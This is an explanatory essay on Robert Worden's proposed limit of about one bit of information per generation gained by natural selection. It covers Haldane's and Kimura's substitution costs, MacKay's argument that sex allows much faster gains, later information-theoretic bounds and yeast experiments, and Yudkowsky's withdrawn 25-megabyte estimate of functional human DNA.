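# Worden's speed limit for evolution, and how natural selection compares with AI as an optimizer

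## How selection adds information to a species, and Worden's limit of about one bit per generation

A speed limit for evolution is an upper bound on the information that a species can gain per generation through natural selection. In a 1995 paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, Robert Worden proposed a limit of roughly one bit of useful design information per generation for a whole species. The idea was later taken up by writers on artificial intelligence, who compare evolution and machine learning as optimizers, or processes that search many possible designs for ones that score well. If evolution gains information as slowly as Worden thought, it has gained less over billions of years than that length of time suggests. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used the limit to argue that at most 25 megabytes of DNA specify a human being, but he later withdrew the calculation. The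 physicist David MacKay had already argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a species gain information far faster.

### Genes, selection and bits

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a long molecule built from four kinds of nucleotide. The human genome has about three billion pairs of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that works as a unit, often by carrying the instructions for a protein, and alleles are different versions of the same gene. New alleles come from mutations, which are random changes in the DNA, usually copying errors that swap one nucleotide for another. Recombination mixes two parents' genes in their offspring during sexual reproduction, making new combinations of existing alleles. According to *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015), a review essay on the limits of selection, most mutations that affect an organism's prospects make them worse.

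An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and its phenotype is its observable body and behaviour. Fitness is the expected number of offspring of an individual or genotype, often taken relative to the population's average. Natural selection occurs when inherited differences between individuals correlate with differences in fitness. The alleles of the fitter individuals then leave more copies and take a growing share of the population. An allele reaches fixation when its share reaches 100%, and the whole replacement is called a substitution. In any finite population, allele shares also change at random from one generation to the next, which is called genetic drift.

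A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Two bits settle a choice among four, so each nucleotide can hold two bits and the human genome at most about six billion. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that the genome probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. By their definition, the information that selection has put into a genome depends on how repeatable the outcome is. Suppose that selection strongly favours one particular nucleotide at each of *n* places in a long stretch of DNA and has no effect on the rest. If evolution ran again under identical conditions, the result would match the first at those *n* places and differ at random elsewhere, so selection has put 2*n* bits into the stretch.

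Hledík and colleagues treat how fast selection can add such information and how much of it selection can maintain against mutation as separate problems, and answering one does not answer the other. A species might gain a bit in every generation for a million years and then stall because mutation had begun to destroy information as quickly as selection restored it. Worden's result is only a limit on the rate of gain (a speed limit), whereas Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes was a limit on how much selection can maintain (a complexity bound).

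### Haldane's deaths and Kimura's bits

J.B.S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, examined how fast selection can work in his 1957 paper "The Cost of Natural Selection", reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He counted the deaths that selection requires. A better allele can replace a worse one only if carriers of the worse one leave fewer offspring, and the speed of replacement is limited because a species can lose only so many offspring.

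The arithmetic is easiest for organisms with a single copy of each gene. Let *p* be the share of the new allele, *q* = 1 − *p* the share of the old one, and *s* the disadvantage of carrying the old one. In each generation, selection removes a fraction *sq* of the population, and the share of the new allele rises by about *spq*. Each unit of rise in *p* therefore requires 1/*p* deaths, measured in population sizes. Adding this up from a starting share *p*₀ to fixation gives a total of −ln *p*₀, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total doesn't depend on *s*, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally more generations. In an example of Nelson's, an allele that starts as one copy among 1,000 individuals requires deaths equal to 6.9 times the population, or 6,900 deaths.

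Haldane's maximum speed depends mainly on how rare the allele is at the start, according to *Substitution load revisited* (2025). He had in mind a change of environment that makes alleles useful which the population already carries at low frequency. In species with two copies of each gene, the number of deaths needed also depends on whether one copy of the new allele is enough to show an effect. Allowing for such cases, Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical number of deaths for one substitution. If selection removes about a tenth of each generation, one substitution then takes 300 generations. Completing it in seven or eight would cut the population's fitness to about 2% of its optimum, which Haldane thought hardly compatible with survival. Two species that differ at 1,000 genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane found this in fair agreement with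 the fossil record, but expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

Haldane doubted that selecting several genes at once would help. He imagined a trillion bacteria that reproduce by copying themselves, with three useful mutations that each occur in one cell in 10,000. About one cell will have all three. For its descendants to take over the population requires as many selective deaths as three substitutions in a row, though Haldane allowed that it might be quicker. The number of deaths is proportional to the logarithm of the starting share, and the logarithm of 10⁻¹² is three times that of 10⁻⁴. His example covers only clones, while the later dispute over Worden's limit concerns species that shuffle their genes.

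The geneticist Motoo Kimura renamed Haldane's cost the "substitutional load" (Kimura 1995, *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*) and expressed it in terms of information. His 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. Under drift alone, an allele with a starting share of *p*₀ reaches fixation with probability *p*₀, so selection that makes its fixation certain supplies log₂(1/*p*₀) bits. Haldane's cost for the same event, in the single-copy case, is ln(1/*p*₀), which is the same quantity in different units.

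The rate of gain is therefore proportional to the load. Kimura had already given the formula in an earlier paper, *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), as *H* = *L*ₑ/ln 2, or about 1.44 *L*ₑ bits per generation, where *L*ₑ is the substitutional load. His estimated load of 0.199 gives a rate of 0.29 bits per generation. He reckoned that this would add up to on the order of 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. He took that total as a measure of how much better organized the higher animals are than their Cambrian ancestors.

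### Worden's measure

Worden's 1995 paper switched from measuring information in genes to measuring it in the phenotype. Worden (2022), a postscript with the same main title, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates the argument and is the source of the examples and formula given here. Genetic information in the phenotype (GIP) measures how narrowly a species' observable traits cluster, relative to another population or an earlier generation. It is a property of a population, not of an individual.

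Suppose that half of species A have blue eyes and half brown, while all of species B have blue eyes. The GIP of B is one bit higher for this trait, because it takes one bit of information to specify the eye colour of a random member of A and none for B. Or suppose that body weights follow a bell curve of 50 kg ± 10 kg in A and 50 kg ± 5 kg in B. Halving the spread also adds one bit, because it halves the range in which a typical weight falls. Worden adds up such contributions over every measurable trait of organs and behaviour, using a sum of the form *p* ln *p* from Claude Shannon's information theory. GIP has no absolute value, since somebody may always think of another trait to measure, but the difference between two populations is well defined once the list of traits is settled.

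GIP has no simple relation to the quantity of DNA. Worden regards the genome as a very inefficient encoding of body and behaviour, using billions of bits of raw sequence to encode a much smaller amount of expressed design. But the information about a phenotype has to be in the genes, so selection cannot specify the phenotype more tightly than it specifies the genotype. Hledík and colleagues prove this in general and credit Worden with a special case.

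Worden calls what GIP measures "useful design information", which slightly overstates it, because GIP depends only on how narrowly traits are distributed. If the average weight in a species rose from 50 kg to 60 kg while the spread stayed at 10 kg, its GIP would not change, even if the heavier animals were much better adapted. A trait that everyone shares by accident also adds as much to GIP as one that everyone shares because it is useful. Hledík and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the distribution of a trait under selection with the distribution that would arise without selection.

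### The limit

If the average mating pair has *N* offspring, Worden's limit on the long-run gain in GIP is approximately log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. Four offspring per pair give a limit of one bit, and sixteen give three. With two offspring, the limit is zero because both must survive to maintain the population, leaving none for selection to eliminate. Doubling the number of offspring adds only one bit, so a pair of fish with a million eggs would have a limit of about 19 bits.

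The quantity log₂(*N*/2) is also the selection pressure in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of offspring born to offspring that breed. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, describes it as a power to eliminate possibilities, where each bit halves the number that remain. If all but two of sixteen children die or fail to breed, the number has been halved three times, for three bits of selection. For mammals, Yudkowsky uses a figure of about one bit, even though many have more than four young, because selection does not always pick the fittest. If a falling tree kills an animal before it breeds, the death uses up reproductive excess but gives no information about the animal's genes.

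For asexual reproduction without mutation, the limit follows from the number of offspring. If each pair has *N* offspring, that is *N*/2 per individual, and in a population of stable size an average of one of these survives to breed. A type does best when all its offspring survive, so its share of the population can grow by at most a factor of *N*/2 per generation. If the population starts as an even mix of eight types, fixing one of them gains three bits and requires its share to grow eightfold. With four offspring per pair, the share can at most double each generation, so going from 1/8 to 1 takes at least three generations, gaining at most one bit per generation. With sixteen offspring per pair, one generation is enough. In general, fixing one of *k* equally common types gains log₂ *k* bits and takes at least log₂ *k* ÷ log₂(*N*/2) generations.

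In this model, mutation slows the gain of information, because harmful mutations undo part of it and helpful ones have to arise before selection can spread them.

Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound, which is higher than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor equal to the number of individuals in the population. They define the cost of selection as how far, in bits, the actual choice of parents departs from a random draw. This cost can never exceed log₂ of the highest relative fitness in the population, which here is at most *N*/2. Kimura and Worden both worked in deterministic settings, where selection alone settles the fate of an allele and each bit gained requires a full bit of cost. Under that assumption, the limit on the cost also limits the gain, which gives log₂(*N*/2) again. Where chance plays a part and selection on each gene is weak, the same cost can yield far more information.

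Selection on a single trait can add information much more slowly than Worden's limit allows. Worden mentions a case in which blue-eyed individuals survive 20% better than brown-eyed ones. The ratio of blue to brown then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Going from 50% blue to 99% blue raises the ratio from 1 to 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 generations. A population that is 99% blue still has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about eye colour, so the gain is 0.92 bits, or an average of about 0.04 bits per generation. That is about a twenty-fifth of the limit for a species with four offspring per pair, even though 20% is a large advantage by most standards. The gain is only 0.006 bits in the first generation and peaks at about 0.06 bits per generation when roughly four in five have blue eyes.

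### Sex, divided populations and the long run

The limit is easiest to establish for asexual species. Most of the 1995 paper argues that it also holds for species that reproduce sexually, for finite populations, and for populations that split for a time into separate groups. Worden concedes that the mathematics for these cases was not rigorous. He expected that any complication he had overlooked might change the result slightly, but that the time needed to find beneficial mutations would have a much larger effect. That is a judgement about biology and does not replace the missing proof. The argument is therefore weakest for sexual species, which include nearly all the animals that anyone wants to apply it to.

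The limit covers all traits together. A species that gains a bit per generation has to divide it among its immune system, limbs, digestion, behaviour and everything else under selection. According to the abstract of the 1995 paper, the typical rate for any one part of the phenotype is a small fraction of a bit. On Worden's account, a larger population does not raise the limit. In Yudkowsky's version too, the bit per generation is for the whole population, not for each individual.

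Worden also restricts the claim to long-run averages, and uses moles to show how a species could briefly exceed the limit. Suppose a single gene had switched off eye growth in moles but left the instructions for building an eye intact in their DNA. If some descendants began living above ground, they could regain complete eyes within a few generations, and their GIP would rise by far more than the limit allows. The limit would still hold on average over a longer period, provided that most evolution produces new traits and only a little restores lost ones.

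A species can briefly exceed the limit even without hidden genes. Imagine a species with four offspring per pair, in which half the members have blue eyes and the rest are divided equally among four other colours. That mix has two bits of uncertainty. If only the blue-eyed members breed, and they breed true, their share doubles in one generation and the species gains both bits, twice the limit. This excess makes up for slower gains earlier. If all five colours had started out equally common, blue would have needed more than one generation at top speed to rise from a fifth to a half, and the species would have gained only about a third of a bit in that time.

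*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay on Tyler's personal website, raises a different objection. Worden's limit depends on the logarithm of the selection pressure, and Tyler notes that nothing in theory keeps that pressure small. Selection can also act on sperm and eggs. A male produces enormous numbers of sperm, and where their success depends on the genes they carry, selection takes place among them without any animal dying. Worden's *N* counts offspring, so it leaves out this selection. The limit of log₂(*N*/2) is therefore wrong for genes that affect sperm or eggs, though these probably exclude many of the genes that build an eye or a brain.

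### What Worden concluded about the human brain

Worden mainly used the limit to ask how much of the human brain is new. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process visual information. Brains have therefore been evolving for half a billion years, which Worden estimates at 100 million generations. If the whole animal can gain about one bit per generation, and we assume for illustration that a tenth of that goes to the nervous system, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte.

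The rapid growth of the human brain occupied only the last 2 million years or so, less than 1% of that time. Even if human ancestors gained a few bits per generation in total, with some portion going to the brain, Worden concludes that the extra design in a human brain is at most a few percent, and that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. On this view the larger brain has more circuits of the old kinds and very few new kinds of circuit. At 20 to 30 years per generation, the averages that Nelson gives for chimpanzees and humans today, 2 million years hold between 70,000 and 100,000 generations. A tenth of a bit in each makes 10,000 bits at the most, or about a kilobyte. (Worden writes of 10,000 generations for the same period, which looks like a slip.)

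The upper limit on new design follows from the speed limit, if the speed limit holds. The 99% figure is less certain, because it comes from dividing one upper limit by another. Ten million bits is the most that an animal brain could contain, and if real primate brains contain much less, the same few thousand new bits are a larger share of the total. The percentage also depends on the assumption that brains gained information at a roughly even pace for 500 million years. Even if the percentage is correct, we can infer little from it about ability, because the argument doesn't establish how much difference a thousand bits of brain design can make.

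Worden has applied the conclusion to language since 1995. According to Tyler, Worden's paper that year denied that humans have a "Language Acquisition Device", an inborn faculty specific to learning language, because there had been no time to evolve one since the split from chimpanzee-like ancestors. Tyler calls this highly dubious. In the 2022 postscript, Worden argues that language must rest mainly on older mental faculties, and that it emerged over up to 2 million years as a display of intelligence, under sexual and social selection.

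The postscript also tries to rule out a rival theory, which Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors published in 2014. They held that the key to language was a single operation called "merge", which makes recursive grammar possible, and that it appeared in one rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. The chance that one individual gets 24 bits right by luck is 2⁻²⁴, and with a breeding population of about 2¹³ the chance that somebody does is 2⁻¹¹, or one in 2,048. This is far more likely than the one in a billion at which Worden says an account can safely be dismissed, and every new generation brings another chance. Worden argues that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for so important an ability, but Bolhuis and his co-authors had themselves called the change "relatively minor".

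## The case that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains

MacKay made his case in a 1999 preprint, *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection*, and again in a 2003 textbook chapter called "Why have sex?". He concluded that a sexual species can gain information at a rate proportional to the square root of its genome size. Worden wrote the 2022 postscript mainly to answer MacKay, who had died in 2016. In it, Worden calculates that MacKay's result could mean 10,000 bits per generation for humans.

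### MacKay's model

In MacKay's model each individual has *G* genes, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. This is called additive fitness, because each gene adds independently to the total. In every generation the population doubles by reproducing, and then the less fit half dies without breeding. Selection with this sharp cut-off is called truncation selection. Doubling means that each pair has four offspring. Worden's limit in that case is one bit per generation, so the two results are directly comparable.

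Suppose *G* is 10,000 and half of the genes are good (*p* = ½). The number of good genes then varies between individuals like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √(*Gp*(1 − *p*)), or 50. The mean of the upper half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of the whole curve, so the first cull adds about 40 good genes to the average. Both the standard deviation and the gain grow as √*G*.

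A population of clones would do just as well in the first generation, but each cull narrows the spread, and only mutation can restore it in clones. Among 1,000 clones, the best starts with about 160 more good genes than the average. After ten doublings its copies fill the population, and further progress then depends on new mutations. In a sexual population, each child takes a random half of its genes from each parent. Two parents with 5,040 good genes each, in partly different places, can have one child with 5,100 and another with 4,980. This reshuffling restores most of the spread, including new extremes for the next cull to select from.

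In the model, once the spread has settled, each cull adds about 0.62√(*Gp*(1 − *p*)) good genes. At that rate, going from half the genes being good to all of them being good takes about 2.5√*G* generations, or 250 for 10,000 genes. The calculation assumes an idealized population large enough that no good version of a gene dies out by chance.

By Haldane's arithmetic, the same change would require far more deaths. Each allele that starts at a frequency of one half requires ln 2, or about 0.7, times the population size in deaths, so 10,000 of them would require about 7,000 times the population size. In MacKay's model the total is only about 250 times the population size, because each animal that dies takes thousands of bad genes with it, and its death counts towards thousands of substitutions at once.

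Mutation alone is much slower because it spoils good genes as readily as it repairs bad ones. When three quarters of the genes are good, three mutations in four do harm. Raising the number of mutations per birth, *M*, gives selection more variation to act on, but that variation grows only as √*M*, while the average damage grows in proportion to *M*. With three quarters of the genes good, the net gain is roughly √*M* − *M*/2 good genes per generation, which peaks at half a gene when *M* is 1. MacKay's figure for a species without recombination is up to about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura and Worden.

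### Good genes and bits

MacKay counts every extra good gene as a bit, which overstates the early gains. Shannon's measure of the uncertainty about a gene that is good with probability *p* is the binary entropy *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is one bit when *p* is ½ and zero when *p* is 1, so selection has put *G*(1 − *h*(*p*)) bits into the genome. The first cull raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.504, which adds 40 good genes but only about 0.46 bits, less than Worden's limit allows.

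Later culls add more bits, because the entropy falls slowly when about half the genes are good and more steeply as that fraction rises. By the same calculation, the second cull adds about 1.1 bits, and the rate peaks at about 60 bits per generation when roughly nine genes in ten are good. After 250 generations the species has gained all 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation. Worden's limit would have allowed 250 bits in that time. MacKay's conclusion therefore still holds under the new measure, but only for the long-run average.

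Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, because a string of *G* two-way choices holds *G* bits whether the choices are good or bad, and only a privileged observer could tell which are which. This is a fair criticism of counting good genes, but it doesn't apply to the repeatability measure of Hledík and colleagues. If evolution ran again in MacKay's model, all 10,000 genes would end up good again, whereas without selection each would be good or bad at random. By this measure the genome has gained 10,000 bits, and nobody needs to know beforehand which versions are good.

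Worden has a better point about phenotypes. The model has only *G* + 1 levels of fitness, so if each level corresponds to one phenotype, the genome specifies only about log₂ *G* bits of phenotype, or 13 bits for 10,000 genes. If all the genes affected a single visible trait, such as body size, the gain in GIP over the 250 generations would be at most about 8 bits, since GIP counts only the narrowing of the trait. The model breaks the limit as Worden defined it only if the genes affect a great many separate traits. Worden thinks that so many different phenotypes would then have exactly the same fitness only by an amazing coincidence, but the model doesn't need exact ties. Genes with slightly unequal effects would behave in much the same way.

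### Rank and survival

MacKay attributed the disagreement to the fact that in his model an individual's fate depends on how it compares with its competitors, whereas Worden assumed that an individual's genotype fixes its chance of having children, whatever its competitors are like. Worden calls this a red herring that makes little difference to his own model, but it makes a large difference to MacKay's. Suppose that an individual's chance of survival were equal to its share of good genes. Half the young would survive at first, as before, but each gene would change the chance of survival by only one in 10,000. Raising the share of good genes from 50% to 99% would take about 39,000 generations, at about a quarter of a bit per generation. Sex and additive fitness are therefore not enough to beat Worden's limit. Deaths also have to depend closely on rank, as they may when animals compete for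 a fixed number of territories, but probably don't when a flood drowns half of them.

### The 40-bit innovation

Worden also tries to show by example that sex cannot help much. He imagines a complex innovation, such as a fish's organ for detecting electric fields, that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance that an individual has all 40 bits right by luck is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps. Worden supposes ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance. With a 2% advantage, this type takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, and then the next stage begins. The whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting any wait for the right variants to appear. Worden sees no way for sex to speed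 up the spread of a variant that already exists, but he grants that the argument is not rigorous and that others might find flaws in it.

The argument assumes, without showing, that the stages run one after another. Sex allows many variants to spread through the same population at once, though it doesn't make any single variant spread faster. In MacKay's model, culling half of each generation is enough to give several thousand genes a 2% advantage each at the same time.

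Worden also says that with a million genes MacKay's model could produce the 40-bit trait in a single generation. But any particular 40 genes would take about 2,500 generations to become good throughout the population, which is longer than Worden's 1,300. The model's total gain is large because the other 999,960 genes improve over the same period.

Some stages do have to wait for others. For example, a lens is of little use without light-sensitive tissue behind it. Sex can even slow evolution when genes are useful only in combination. Suppose that Worden's 4 bits are four separately inherited genes, that half the population has the useful version of each, and that only the full set brings the 2% advantage. Because a carrier's children often inherit only part of the set, one stage then takes about 290 generations with sex, about twice as long as among clones.

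### How far genes depend on each other

Worden's main objection is that additive fitness is unrealistic. How a protein folds is a very complicated function of its sequence, so switching its DNA letters one at a time, in any order, would not steadily improve it. Many chemical processes in the cell are chains or cycles in which every reaction needs its own working enzyme, so fitness is at least a product of different genes' contributions, not a sum. Worden adds that one wrong detail in an eye or a brain can stop the whole organ from working.

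However, MacKay's argument still works if gene effects multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change how individuals rank. Truncation selection depends only on rank, so the same individuals breed. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, assume that gene effects multiply and then work with the logarithm of fitness as a sum. Genes that are fatal when bad also cause little trouble for the argument, because a living species already has good versions of nearly all of them.

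The model fails under stronger forms of epistasis, which is the dependence of one gene's effect on which other genes are present. If a version of a gene helps alongside some genes and harms alongside others, selection has no fixed good version to favour. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, use a standard model in which a population starts with one random genome and improves by one mutation at a time until no single change would help. Without epistasis, it always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of the sites. With maximal epistasis, a change at any site alters the effects of changes at every other site, and only about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations reach fixation in a genome of *L* sites. For a bacterium with 5 million sites, that is about 17 mutations, or one site in 300,000. The rest of the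 genome is as random as it was at the start, even though any single change to it would now do harm.

Evolution in such a world would barely progress, and Worden's limit would be far above the actual rate. Peck and Waxman call epistasis ubiquitous in living organisms, but the maximal case is an extreme chosen because it is easy to analyse. MacKay tried a milder form, in which fitness depended partly on products of pairs of genes, and the √*G* result held. Worden replies that this is effectively still additive. In the simulations of *Family-based selection*, a 2025 paper, interactions between pairs of sites slowed the response to selection, but after 100 generations the total response was similar to that without them.

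MacKay's argument requires the variation within a population to behave additively, which can be true even if the workings of an animal involve many interactions. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, found that most genetic variance remains additive where epistasis is present. For most traits, epistasis increased the additive part on average, which should speed up the response to selection, though the paper describes the evidence from other species as limited.

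Breeding experiments support the same conclusion. Barton (2022) says in *The “New Synthesis”* that artificial selection on almost any trait gives a steady response for at least hundreds of generations if the population is large enough. Most of the response comes from variation that was there at the start. Recombination reshuffles it into genotypes that the original population didn't contain, which is the mechanism MacKay describes. Barton explains the success with the "infinitesimal model", in which the spread among siblings doesn't depend on their parents' trait values. The model can hold even with epistasis, if the variation in the population is small compared with the extremes that could evolve from it, but Barton doubts that it holds over evolutionary timescales.

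### Where the good genes come from

MacKay's population starts with a good version of every gene common. Worden objects that bad alleles vastly outnumber good ones, and that finding a good one takes many generations. This limitation is serious because the model uses up all its initial variation in 250 generations of rapid progress. After that, the rate depends on new mutations and on how well recombination brings them together.

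*Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (Neher, Shraiman and Fisher, 2010) models adaptation in organisms such as yeast, which mostly reproduce asexually and mate occasionally. In small populations, the rate of adaptation is proportional to the supply of beneficial mutations. In large ones, it grows only with the logarithm of that supply, but it also grows with the square of the recombination rate, so mating twice as often makes adaptation about four times as fast.

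In animals that always reproduce sexually, genes that sit close together on a chromosome still tend to be inherited together, and beneficial mutations in different individuals slow each other's spread. Weissman and Barton find that this limits the rate to about one substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations. (A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome in which about 1% of eggs or sperm have a crossover, the point where recombination switches between the two parental copies.) The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, which would allow about 17 substitutions per generation. That is well above Worden's limit, but it is a best case that assumes no harmful mutations, no harmful interactions between the beneficial ones and an endless supply of improvements.

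### A general bound

The general bound of Hledík and colleagues holds even when fitness isn't additive. The information a population gains in one generation is on average at most *kNC* bits. *N* is the number of individuals in the population, unlike Worden's *N*. *k* is the number of parents that selection helps to choose for each offspring, which is one in asexual species and two in sexual ones. *C* is the cost of selection per choice of parent, in bits. When half the population breeds, *C* is one bit, because it takes one bit to specify which half a parent came from.

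The proof treats a generation as *kN* separate draws of a parent. Selection can bias each draw by up to *C* bits, so it has at most *kNC* bits of control over that generation. The information gained cannot exceed this total, and it may be less because some of the control may affect only the route by which the population reaches its final state.

Strong selection wastes most of its control on the path an allele's frequency takes, rather than on whether the allele is fixed. Suppose that one individual in a population of 100 asexual organisms carries a new allele, and that selection is so strong that only this individual breeds. The allele is fixed in one generation. Selection has biased each of the 100 draws by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but they all pick the same allele, so the total gain is only 6.6 bits. That is one bit for each bit of cost, the same rate that Kimura and Worden gave. Under weak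 selection, the allele's frequency changes much as it would by chance, and only the odds of the final outcome shift. The gain can then approach *N* bits for each bit of cost, where *N* is the population size. The gain from any one gene is tiny, since doubling an allele's chance of fixation from 1% to 2% adds only about 0.006 bits. Large gains therefore need weak selection on very many genes.

Hledík and colleagues consider a human population of 10,000 breeding individuals with a cost of 0.03 bits, which they call meager. With *k* = 2, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's maximum capacity. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and because changes in the direction of selection could have undone earlier gains. The bound is also only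 an upper limit, and it is just twice as high for sexual species as for asexual ones. It therefore cannot by itself explain the large advantage of sex in MacKay's model, which requires recombination to keep supplying new combinations.

### Experiments on sex and adaptation

Biologists have tested whether sex speeds up adaptation in organisms that can reproduce sexually or asexually. Nick Colegrave did so in 2002 with the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. According to *Adaptation in Outbred Sexual Yeast is Repeatable, Polygenic and Favors Rare Haplotypes*, early experiments on this alga found that even a little recombination led to lasting gains in fitness over purely asexual populations. But they included at most three rounds of recombination and couldn't identify the genetic changes responsible.

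Michael McDonald and colleagues tracked genetic changes directly in a 2016 yeast experiment, described in the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. In the asexual populations, clearly harmful mutations sometimes spread through the whole population because they were in the same genome as a strongly beneficial one. In the sexual populations, recombination separated the two, and selection then removed the harmful mutations. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, reached the same explanation by comparing yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex. Their experiment ran for 300 generations of cell division with 11 rounds of sex.

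Sex can also help by bringing beneficial alleles together, which is closer to MacKay's model. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, a 2017 study, found this effect at the start of adaptation in small algae-eating animals kept in salty water with little food. The review *Embracing Complexity* reports that yeast populations that begin with plenty of genetic variation adapt rapidly, that sex makes their adaptation more efficient, and that existing variants respond to selection before new mutations do. Separate populations often change in parallel, so the outcome is at least partly repeatable.

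These experiments support the view that recombination helps selection, but they measure growth, survival or changes in allele frequency, not bits. The same rise in fitness could come from one mutation with a large effect or from slight shifts in a thousand genes, and the information gained could be very different. A sexual population that adapts faster than an asexual one may still gain less than a bit per generation. MacKay's rate also requires large inherited differences in fitness in every generation, and Barton says the size and source of those differences remain quite unclear, even in experiments where sex has a short-term advantage.

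## Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte bound and why the calculation failed

Yudkowsky published the 25-megabyte figure on 4 November 2007 in the blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that copying errors limit how much design a species can hold, so beyond some point more time adds nothing. He was answering the suggestion that 3.85 billion years of natural selection must add up to more than human intelligence can match.

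### From one bit to 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky's argument combines a selection pressure of about one bit per generation in mammals with the rule "one mutation, one death", where failing to breed counts as a death. Suppose that copying errors create a harmful version of a gene in a fraction *μ* of births, and that carrying it reduces the chance of survival by *s*. The harmful version spreads until its share of the population, *q*, is large enough for the losses, *sq*, to match the new arrivals, *μ*. It then causes *μ* deaths per birth, whatever the value of *s*. A fatal mutation kills its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 reaches about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death. Maintaining an unimportant gene therefore takes as many deaths as maintaining a vital one. Hledík and colleagues trace this reasoning to a paper that Haldane published in 1937, twenty years before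 his work on the number of deaths needed for a substitution.

Mammals make roughly one copying error per 100 million bases (letters of DNA) per generation. If a genome had 100 million bases at which any change did harm, each new copy would bring one harmful mutation on average. Yudkowsky reckoned that one bit of selection could support no more than 100 million such bases. At two bits per base, they hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. This is about 3% of the human genome, and he concluded that nearly all the DNA that looked like junk was junk.

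The step from one bit to one mutation is only approximate. If *n* bases matter and an error in any of them is fatal, a fraction e^(−*nμ*) of the young have no fatal error. A species that can survive losing half its young needs this fraction to be at least ½, so *n* can be at most ln 2/*μ*, which is 69 million bases or 17 megabytes. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a similar limit in the 1970s for the first self-copying molecules.

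A wiki page on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, distinguishes his contribution from the ideas he borrowed. The figure of one bit per generation came from Worden. George Williams had argued in the 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* that most species reached their maximum complexity long ago, and the idea of such a maximum goes back to Kimura or even to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Yudkowsky's contribution was to try to calculate the maximum. He added that animals probably reached it within 100 million generations of becoming multicellular, and have since replaced old adaptations with new ones without increasing the total.

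Biologists have made similar calculations. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) starts from estimates that each human birth adds 70 to 150 new mutations and that the species can tolerate about one harmful mutation per birth, so at most 1% of the genome can have a function that depends on its exact sequence. This percentage is lower than Yudkowsky's partly because the calculation counts mutations in both parents' copies. The article then raises the limit to 10%, citing models in which a species can sustain several slightly harmful mutations per birth.

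### Error-correcting codes and a simulation

In a blog post from the same week, *Deoxyribononapproximability*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out a loophole. Engineers protect data by storing extra bits that let a receiver work out which bits have been damaged. If genomes used such an error-correcting code, with some genes making up for errors in others, they could hold far more than 10⁸ bits at the same error rate. Aaronson thought this unlikely in real organisms, because changing a single base sometimes has terrible effects, and because too good a code would also block beneficial mutations. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not discovered such a code.

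Aaronson also derived the testable prediction that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. A commenter objected that species differ in their mutation rates and numbers of offspring. Aaronson then restated the limit as proportional to (log₂ *K* − 1)/*μ*, where *K* is the number of offspring per pair and *μ* is the mutation rate. This expression is Worden's limit divided by *μ*.

Commenters who had read MacKay raised the objection that undid the calculation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, defended MacKay's √*G* result with a small example. Two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Two of their four children have 110 good genes, and the other two have 90 and die. One generation has then lowered the average number of bad genes by ten rather than one. Yudkowsky replied that sending ten bits, each with a 60% chance of being right, does not amount to sending six bits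 of information. Wei Dai agreed and calculated that it amounts to only 0.29 bits, but noted that the total still grows in proportion to the number of bits sent.

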